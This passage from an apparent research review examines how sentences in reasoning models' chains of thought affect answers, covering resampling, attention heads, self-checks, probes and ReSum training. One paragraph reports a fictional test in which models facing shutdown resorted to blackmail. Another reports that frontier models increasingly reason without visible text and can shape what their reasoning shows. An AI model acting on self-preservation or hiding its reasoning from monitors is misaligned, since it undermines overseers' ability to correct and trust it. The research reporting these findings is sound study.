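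Suppose a problem has two likely answers, 19 and 20, with these invented frequencies:

| Invented example | Continuations | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Replacement with a different meaning | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Replacement with a similar meaning | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The importance is 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.20), or about 0.58. Without the third step, the 40 similar replacements would shift the second distribution to 50/50 and lower the score to 0.22. The score is never negative, so a sentence that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as one that leads it back to the right one.

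On this measure, plan generation and uncertainty management scored higher on average than calculation and fact retrieval. Self-checks scored lower, and statements of the final answer lowest. Plan generation and uncertainty management had the same advantage in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The two measures rank calculations so differently because the model would usually have done the same calculation anyway. Counterfactual importance is high where the reasoning could have gone another way, so a calculation can score low even when the plan can't be carried out without it. The scores for calculations are also less certain, because the model seldom writes anything different in their place, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ.

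The same continuations can show whether one sentence makes a particular later sentence more likely. In one trace, the model had to say how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number 488 pages. Writing "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would later propose going through every step again. An earlier summary, which added up the 4s to 187, lowered by 0.22 the probability that the model would later recount the 4s in the hundreds place. The total should have been 188, though the mistake was in the units place. This resembles the pencil trace, where "which I have checked" may have discouraged a check. This is only weak evidence, because the team picked the example from hundreds of sentence pairs as an illustration, and the model did the recount anyway.

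### Following attention between sentences

Resampling shows that a sentence matters but not how it influences later text. One possible route is attention, which each layer computes in separate components called attention heads. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which the team calls receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. The team finds these heads using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

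The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. They attended most to plans, doubts and self-checks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same scoring to a smaller model from the same family, and many of the influential sentences were again planning or self-reflective. A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences share attention with more other sentences.

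To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, the team disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on a set of 32 problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they disabled receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they disabled other heads in the same layers. Disabling only 256 heads produced a small gap (48.8% against 52.7%). Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to most are the reason.

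Attention suppression addresses that question more directly. The team left the text in place but stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed at each later token. This is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. Its weakness is that such gaps in attention never occur in normal use, so the model may behave oddly when one is introduced.

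| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Resampling and suppression | 0.20 |
| Resampling and suppression, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
| Resampling and receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Suppression and receiver heads | 0.19 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between resampling and suppression substantial, given that the two capture different aspects of causation and resampling is noisy. The correlation between them is positive in 19 of the 20 traces. Still, the correlations are low, and a sentence's rank on one measure is a poor guide to its rank on another. The measures agree better about kinds of sentence, and plans and doubts rank high on both resampling and receiver heads. Self-checks are an exception because they receive a lot of attention but have low counterfactual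 importance.

### A plan that redirected a calculation

The paper examines in detail one trace in which the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model began with 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19.

Between sentences 6 and 12, the proportion of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, fell steadily. In sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal", the model proposes working out the number of bits from the decimal value. Accuracy rose sharply in continuations that included this sentence, and no other sentence in the trace had a higher counterfactual importance. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal this effect, because the model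 has so far made a plan but calculated nothing new.

The model then carried out the plan by converting the number to 419,430, placing this between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and concluding that it needs 19 bits. It noticed the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, repeated the conversion, and finally suggested that leading zeros explained the difference. Attention suppression showed some of the links between these steps. Suppressing attention to sentence 12, where the model first doubted the answer of 20, had a marked effect on sentence 43, where it got 19, and on sentence 66, where it suggested the explanation.

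Sentence 12 had already mentioned converting the number, and even a possible leading zero, yet accuracy was still falling at that point. Mentioning the idea evidently helped less than choosing a method. The paper also lists five replacements the model wrote for sentence 13. The two that led to the right answer proposed converting the whole number. One that led to a wrong answer also began "Let me try converting", but proposed converting only the first few digits. This suggests that the method mattered more than the phrasing, though five replacements are a very small sample.

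### Could the plan be only a record?

The common-cause explanation would be that the model was already set to use the decimal method, and that this produced both sentence 13 and the calculation. Resampling is a good test of this because both sets of continuations start from the same text and the same activations, and differ only in which words the software sampled next. If the method had been fixed in advance, the model would have returned to it after writing a different sentence, and sentence 13 would have scored close to zero.

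A high score therefore shows that the choice was still partly open when the sentence began, but not that the whole sentence was needed. Once the software has picked "Alternatively", the model may already be set to try a new method, and the remaining words may only describe it. Later steps may also use what the model computed and stored while writing the sentence, rather than the words themselves, as in Li's experiments with the cache.

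The result also applies only where the outcome is still open. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model got right about half the time, and left out sentences after the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues found that probes could often predict the answer or decision before the reasoning began, so a plan written in that reasoning may well record a choice the model had already made. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Stopping them there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance. Plans that a model writes after it has settled on an answer can hardly affect that answer.

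#### Wording

Resampling replaces the sentence's words along with its meaning. Step 3 discards continuations with similar meaning but different words, which the paraphrase test needs to separate the effects of wording and meaning. Single words can have large effects. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models whose training data mixed straightforward solutions with solutions full of backtracking. Starting the reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" was enough to trigger backtracking and more verification. On arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, forcing this style improved performance by up to 60%. "Okay" and "Alright" don't state a plan, so part of the effect of a sentence that starts with "Wait" could likewise come from a habit triggered by the word itself.

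Backtracking may have a large effect without helping. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that an isolated early correction is often compatible with a right answer, while clusters of backtracking late in a trace tend to go with wrong ones. This is a correlation, and the late clusters may only be a sign that the model is already having trouble.

#### Restatement

If someone removes a plan from a chain of thought, the model may write it again two sentences later, which makes the plan look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by resampling repeatedly until the content no longer reappears. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears later.

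They applied this to four models in a fictional scenario where an AI system learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, but plans scored higher than other kinds on the stricter measure. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003).

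The stricter measure, however, can make a blackmail plan look decisive even if the plan only accompanies the decision. It selects continuations in which no such plan ever appears, and in those the model has very likely decided against blackmail for some other reason. The ordinary measure avoids this problem because it selects only on the replacement sentence.

Having the model write the replacement sentence may also make the replacement more likely to affect the text that follows, though Macar and colleagues' results differed by task. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next stretch of text, compared with 11.4% of sentences the model had produced itself at that point. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model can detect an altered number and work around it. On MATH problems the pattern reversed, and 9.2% of handwritten sentences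 had no visible effect, compared with 32.3% of the model's own.

### A cheaper estimate: AttriCoT

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations for each sentence of a 144-sentence trace add up to 14,400. AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues' method, removes one step at a time from a single finished trace and generates no new text. The model processes the trace once per removal, for perhaps 150 passes in total.

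The method rests on a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. For output sentence yₜ, the equation is:

log P(yₜ | earlier text) ≈ γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ·[xₛ present] + Σ_τ β_τₜ·[y_τ present]

The xₛ are sentences of the question, the y_τ are earlier sentences of the output, and each bracket is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient β_τₜ is the influence of sentence τ on sentence t. In the basic version, it is essentially the drop in the log probability of sentence t, averaged over its tokens, when sentence τ is missing.

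To compare methods, Wei and colleagues removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much less probable the later sentence became. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better of two versions of the *Thought Anchors* suppression method, depending on the model. It also scored higher in nearly every comparison on four other datasets. The test favours AttriCoT, though, because both measure how much log probability drops when sentences are removed, while suppression measures how the whole distribution of possible next tokens changes.

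The equation also adds up influences one by one, so it can miss the influence of sentences that can substitute for each other, like the two copies of a partial sum in Kang and colleagues' addition traces. Removing one copy at a time could give both a low score. Wei and colleagues have not yet compared types of sentence, so AttriCoT doesn't provide independent evidence that plans matter more than calculations.

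### Whether a plan exists before the model writes it

If a model's activations contained the whole solution from the start, a written plan would copy something the model already had. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such a solution in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (earlier titled *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*). They trained probes on activations throughout the reasoning to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks.

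In one task, the models determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, working through it digit by digit. Until the last digit, the probe predicted the answer no better than chance (0.49 to 0.52). After the last digit, its score rose to 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. Predictions of later tokens also became less accurate the further ahead those tokens were. The probes could estimate the length of the reasoning well only on tasks where the length of the input determines it.

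On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe often predicted the answer early, but these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues regard them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan. This helps reconcile their findings with those of Cox and colleagues, whose probes did worst on logical deduction.

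However, none of the three targets is a plan in the sense of sentence 13. A model can have a plan to convert a number to decimal without representing the result, just as a person can start a long division without knowing the answer. The probes give evidence against the model working out the solution in advance, but they don't show whether it has chosen a method before writing it down.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined reasoning in which a model names several candidate answers before choosing one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could predict that name 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the model's final answer scored only 22.1%, close to chance. A probe can therefore succeed by picking up the words that the model is about to write, which might partly explain the jump at the last digit in Xu's task. With Qwen3-8B on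 general knowledge questions, however, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. Han and colleagues also point out that a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

How early a probe can detect a written plan therefore matters. If it can detect the plan only a few tokens before the model writes it, it may be detecting only the coming sentence. For problems that take many steps, Xu's results and the resampling results together suggest that models often decide how to proceed as they write, so writing a plan can be part of making that decision.

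## Checking an answer after it has been found

After reaching an answer, a reasoning model often writes something like "Wait, let me check" and goes through the problem again, sometimes several times. Bogdan and colleagues found that self-checks had less influence on the final answer than plans did, even though a remark about the reasoning should be especially useful once there is a definite result to test. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often such checks change the answer.

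### Counting the checks that change an answer

The team had a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, mark every line in each trace that gave a candidate answer, right or wrong. A line counted if it stated the answer or left only a trivial step, such as taking the last three digits of a number. Four people reviewed 426 of these candidates and judged about 94% correctly extracted. The team calls the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if it keeps a right answer or repeats the same wrong one, and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. It can also change a right answer to a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another.

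The study covered eight models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. The easiest was MATH500, a selection from MATH, and the hardest were the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Each model produced 3,427 traces. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of a model's tokens but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B gave 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025.

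These percentages make the checks look less useful than they were. Most first answers were already right, and no check can correct a right answer. It is more informative to ask how much the number of wrong answers fell between the first candidate and the end. The paper's accuracy figures give very different results for different models and problems:

| Model and problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Change in wrong answers |
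|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | −67% |
| Magistral-Small, Olympiad Bench | 68.9% | 77.5% | −28% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AMC | 92.8% | 90.7% | +29% |

The first row is probably too favourable. The extractor was wrong about 6% of the time, and only 7.8% of first answers on MATH500 were wrong, so in some apparent corrections the first answer may already have been right and the extractor misread it.

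Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the checks that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, made after a first answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to the formatting. QwQ-32B corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones.

A model that checks its answer to confirm it can also come close to finding an error and still miss it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. A model has to count the ways to arrange three maths books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. The two subjects form two blocks that can go in either order, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. While checking, the model notes that there are two blocks, but then it returns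 to its earlier idea that the maths block has six possible positions, gets 4,320, and writes "Yes, that's correct."

### What training on more reflection teaches

Models learn well from traces full of checks, even though the checks change so little. To find out why, *First Try Matters* built six training sets from correct traces, cutting them after the first candidate answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest covered only 3,405. The paper then trained two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set.

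With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest ones gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. The checks added the other 0.3 and used about 5,600 extra tokens per problem. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, and checks contributed 1.15 of it. The team suspects that traces with more reflection expose a model to more ways of solving the same problem. If so, meta-level text can improve object-level reasoning through training even when it has little effect in the trace where it appears.

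Training models on more examples in which a check fixed an error did not make them better at correction. Whether the share of such examples was 0%, 100% or somewhere in between, the next candidate after a wrong one was right about 5% of the time in Llama and 4% in Qwen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, had a similar result. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points but the contribution of checks by only 0.1.

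### Stopping early and removing "wait"

The team next tried cutting the checks short. A small model detected candidate answers in Qwen3-8B's output, and another used the problem to determine beforehand whether to stop at the first candidate or allow a third. Together they cut token use by 24.5% but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%, which means about a fifth more wrong answers. When the team always stopped at the first candidate, wrong answers on MATH500 more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

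Other researchers let the model continue but block the words it uses to start a check. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, introduced NoWait, which makes 17 words almost impossible to generate, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "verify". Liu, Shen and colleagues found that the first word of a reflection tends to have a lower probability when the reflection merely affirms earlier work. When they resampled from that point, the model often continued the solution instead. They therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold.

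| Method | Model | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoWait | QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | −30% |
| NoWait | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| NoWait | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
| NoWait | Kimi-VL-A3B | EMMA-mini (images) | 34.8% | 27.5% | −60% |
| Selective | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Four maths sets | 64.9% | 64.2% | −18.7% |
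| Selective | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Four maths sets | 81.3% | 82.0% | −14.3% |
| Selective | QwQ-32B | Four maths sets | 92.2% | 92.1% | −9.1% |
| Selective | Qwen3-32B | Four maths sets | 92.5% | 91.9% | −8.4% |

Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, each run five times, so a difference of two percentage points is only three answers out of 150. The selective results also look somewhat better than they should, because Liu, Shen and colleagues highlight different thresholds for different models after seeing the scores. The reductions in length are much clearer. A remark like "wait" clearly affects the later reasoning (S → R in the earlier notation), but the extra reasoning usually has little effect on the answer.

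This doesn't mean that the models can do without checking their answers. On one problem, Qwen3-32B normally worked through the same algebra five times. Under NoWait, it still discarded a false solution and tested the remaining one in the original equations, but only once.

Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, which had learned by imitating another model's traces, did worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues think such models depend on the familiar form of the text and fail to verify their work without it. But the list of banned words also includes everyday ones such as "now", "other" and "any", so part of the loss may come from disrupting ordinary sentences.

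### Answers that a model has before it writes them

Checks would be expected to change little if the model was already sure of its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and often requires only recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

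- An attention probe used the activations from all positions up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and could reply that it contained no answer yet.

If the first two methods identify the answer well before the monitor can, the team calls the reasoning performative. *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where most of the team work, explains that the term isn't meant to accuse the models of deception. Training rewards right answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model.

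On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor lagged behind. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, yet DeepSeek-R1 still produced text about needing to recall the term and went through the options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning seems to have been partly performative even on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions.

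How early an answer can be decoded depends on how hard the question is for the particular model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the answer was harder to decode early in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 than in the largest, presumably because the smaller ones had to work out what the largest could recall.

#### Whether "wait" marks real doubt

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether remarks such as "wait" accompany real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. This ratio of about two to one is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief.

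The timing is even less clear. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's remarks about reconsidering tended to come after the probe's prediction shifted, as if they described a change that had already happened. In GPT-OSS-120B, the remarks tended to come first. Both patterns depended heavily on how many steps the team allowed between the two events. The results neither support nor rule out the possibility that an internal state of doubt causes both the remark and the change of answer.

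#### How much text follows the last change

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced the model to answer after every sentence of a trace. Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in an average of only 32% of cases and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The rate of change varied widely by task. In the unfiltered traces, the answer changed at least once in about 80% of mathematics problems with a numerical answer, 41% of multiple-choice questions and 2% of choices between tools. The 2% figure fits what Esakkiraja and colleagues found about decisions to call a tool.

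Models also produced surplus text on harder tests. On GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions), 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change to the answer. This is compatible with what Boppana and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond, because a model can work out its answer in the text and then keep writing.

But nobody can tell which change is the last until the trace is complete, and the text after it may include a check that would have caught an error. A practical stopping rule therefore has to rely on a prediction. Datta and colleagues used a probe to decide when to stop, which saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe was 95% confident. This saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, and saved 33%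 on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy.

An answer that a probe can detect may still be open to change. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026), another account of the steering experiments described earlier, Cox and colleagues report repeating them on a model trained to reason. Steering flipped few answers, whether along the probe's direction or an unrelated one.

### Reasoning without visible text

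DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B date from 2025, and newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training.

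If performative reasoning depends on what a model can work out silently, it should spread to harder problems as models improve. The best models may now reason performatively on GPQA-Diamond, as DeepSeek-R1 did on MMLU-Redux. The checks in a trace also become harder to interpret, because a model may check an answer without writing the check down, or write out a check it has already completed internally. The institute nevertheless says that other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

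### When a check is worth making

Some checks do find errors. In one geometry problem, DeepSeek-R1 calculated an area of 81 for a triangle, then detected that this was impossible because part of the triangle was supposed to have an area of 288. It traced the error to coordinates it had taken from the code for the diagram, which was not to scale, and started again. Chen and colleagues found that such diagnoses were rare, and that models usually restarted without looking for the cause of the error.

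They then took 62 traces in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each one off after that answer, and prompted the model to explain the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The model then corrected 43 of the 62, though it might have corrected some of these on any second attempt. Because all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, the experiment also could not show how many right answers the same prompt would cause the model to change to wrong ones.

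*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a theory of why finding the mistake in a failed attempt matters so much. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each with one right option and one wrong one. A model that guesses has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, or about one in a million. But suppose that after each failure the model finds its earliest mistake and never repeats it. Each failure then settles one step, so the model succeeds by the 21st attempt. Ruling out a wrong first step eliminates half of all possible solutions, whereas ruling out a wrong last step eliminates only one.

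The general result allows for less reliable checks. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed is at most about

T ≈ nWm + (nW / rη) × log(1/γ) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ)

Here n is the number of steps and W is the number of options at each step. Once the same mistake has occurred m times, the check identifies it as the earliest mistake with probability at least r. Each time it does, the score of the wrong option falls by η. If the model has made no mistake so far, it chooses a right next step with probability at least γ. The acceptable risk of failure is δ. The number of attempts grows in proportion to n, whereas with guessing it would grow exponentially.

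The gain disappears if the checks find errors only in the second half of a solution until none are left there, because the chance of getting the first step right then does not improve for 2^(n/2) attempts. Confirming an answer can even lower the chance of success if it makes a wrong step more likely, as "Yes, that's correct" after 4,320 could.

The theory assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has rejected. Real models often do, and Wolf and colleagues blame this for many of the failures they observed. They also resampled from points along successful AIME 2025 traces by a small DeepSeek model. Most self-corrections hardly changed the chance of reaching the right answer, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal.

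A check can therefore be worth making even if it almost never changes anything. Let a be the chance that the first answer is right, c the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose 90% of first answers are right (a = 0.90), and a check corrects 30% of the wrong ones (c = 0.30) and spoils 1% of the right ones (s = 0.01). About 96% of checks don't change whether the answer is right, but the share of wrong answers still falls from 10% to 7.9%. If errors are serious, that reduction may justify a lot of extra text. On easier problems, where a is 0.98, the same check does slightly more harm than good. Models would therefore benefit most from checking where they are likely to be wrong, but *First Try Matters* found that they check most on easy problems.

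In many traces the first answer was right, so there was no error to find, and researchers cannot estimate c for these traces by counting changed answers. They can learn more by planting an error. In the addition experiment described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B usually fixed the planted error, so a model that usually confirms its work can still notice an error, at least in simple arithmetic.

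## Adding, removing and rewriting summaries within a trace

Experimenters can change a summary without changing the reasoning before it. In *ReSum*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) came close to this while training small models on mathematics. They inserted phrases such as "in summary" where a model had not written one, removed them where it had, and let the model continue with its earlier reasoning still available to read.

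A different method, also called *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), comes from Alibaba and is designed for agents that search the web. When an agent's history nears the model's context limit, a separate model summarizes it, and the agent restarts with only the question and the summary. In the 2026 method, the model writes its own summaries and keeps the history.

### Uncertainty around a summary

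Wang and colleagues began with two pilot studies. In the first, they measured how uncertain a model was about its next token, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

The sum covers every possible next token v. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has probability 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

Entropy was high just before a summary phrase and fell sharply after it. The team concludes that self-summarization is an "intrinsic control mechanism" that starts when the model is uncertain and reduces that uncertainty. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this would be monitoring followed by control.

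A simpler explanation is that after "to summarize", the model mostly repeats results already in the text, which are easy to predict. Entropy is probably high before most kinds of sentence, because a model that has just finished a step could start its next sentence in many ways. Entropy after "to summarize" would be just as low if the model were repeating a wrong result. Testing whether a summary makes the answer more certain would require resampling from just before and just after it, much as Bogdan and colleagues did with single sentences, and checking whether the answers vary less after the summary.

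In two of the paper's three example traces, the phrase "To summarize" comes when the work is nearly done. In one, the model has to count the four-digit numbers whose digits are all from 1 to 4 and add up to 10. By the time it writes the phrase, it has found 84 candidates and 40 to exclude, so it only has to subtract.

### Phrases inserted into wrong traces

In the second pilot, the team intervened by cutting wrong traces at several positions and generating 100 continuations, with and without a summary phrase at the cut. Adding the phrase consistently led to more right answers, with gains of up to 30%.

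A common cause can't explain this difference, because the researchers decided where the phrase went. But they inserted only the opening words, and the model wrote the summary itself, if it wrote one. The benefit could have come from restating the results or from looking at the problem again.

The third example trace, from a model trained with ReSum, illustrates the difficulty. The model was solving √(x + 3) + √(x − 2) = 5. It proposed x = 7, substituted this into the equation and got about 5.4. It then wrote "To summarize, it seems there was an error in the verification", solved the equation again by hand and found the right answer, 6. The summary was wrong, because the verification was correct and the error was the proposed solution, x = 7. The failed check may have been enough by itself to make the model start again.

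Like the earlier experiment on 62 uncorrected answers, the pilot used only wrong traces, so it doesn't show how many right answers the phrase would change to wrong ones.

### How the training works

ReSum builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In ReSum, the group consists of 16 traces. In the configuration that worked best, four of them are complete attempts, and each of these has three branches:

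- Where the model wrote a summary phrase, the training program cuts the trace, removes the phrase and lets the model continue.
- If there are too few such places, the program cuts the trace at a random point, adds a phrase and lets the model continue.

Each trace then receives a reward:

reward = correct + (0.2 × own + 0.05 × inserted) / (own + inserted)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, "own" is the number of summary phrases the model wrote, and "inserted" is the number the program added. A trace with no phrases gets no bonus. Because the bonus is an average, ten phrases earn no more than one. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong trace scores 0.2 if it has a summary phrase the model wrote and 0 if it doesn't.

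To turn rewards into a training signal, the program divides the traces into those with a summary phrase (group S) and those without (group N), and compares every trace with both groups:

advantage = (reward − mean of S) / spread of S + (reward − mean of N) / spread of N

The spread is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a trace more likely in future, and a negative one less likely. The team intends the comparison with group N to stop the model from giving worse answers in order to collect the bonus.

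Suppose each group has eight traces and half of the answers in each are right, so summarizing makes no difference to accuracy.

| Trace | Reward | Compared with S | Compared with N | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a summary phrase | 1.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Right, without one | 1.0 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Wrong, with a summary phrase | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Wrong, without one | 0 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −2.4 |

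Right answers still score higher than wrong ones. But traces with a summary phrase have an average advantage of +0.4 and those without have −0.4, so training makes the phrases more common even though they don't help. If every answer to a question is wrong, the traces' rewards differ only by the bonus. If a model summarizes more after this training, that doesn't necessarily mean summaries are useful to it.

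The groups also don't match the intervention exactly. If the model writes another phrase after the program removes one, the trace counts as part of group S. The comparison therefore depends partly on what the model wrote, which brings back the possibility of a common cause.

### Results of the training

The team tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems. The strongest competing method was DGPO, a variant of GRPO that accounts for each problem's difficulty.

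| Model | Before training | GRPO | DGPO | ReSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.8% | 29.4% | 30.7% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.0% | 25.5% | 27.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.6% |

The paper's two headline figures, an average gain of 4% and traces 18.6% shorter, use different baselines. Both are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the gain is four percentage points over GRPO, while the reduction in length is relative to DGPO. ReSum gained only 1.9 points over DGPO. On a fourth model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, it gained 2.3 points over GRPO. These are all small models from 2024, and the team limited their output to 4,096 tokens, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at much greater length.

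Still, the traces were both shorter and more accurate, which is notable because extra summaries might be expected to make them longer. The model did write more early in training, and Wang and colleagues attribute the later reduction to fewer endless retries. They found the largest gain over DGPO, about 6 points, on the hardest problems in MATH500.

They explain the benefit as compression, in which a faithful summary keeps what later reasoning needs and removes redundant history. But ReSum removes no history and only adds words to it. The mathematical argument in the paper doesn't fill this gap. It assumes that adding a faithful summary changes the distribution of continuations by at most a small amount δ, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also assumes that the expected reward changes by at most L times the distance between two such distributions. If G is the gain from summarizing,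 it follows that

G ≥ −L√(δ/2)

so a faithful summary can do little harm. However, the same assumptions also give G ≤ L√(δ/2), which means that it can do little good either. For a real benefit, the team relies on an informal argument about removing redundant text.

### Whether any pause would do

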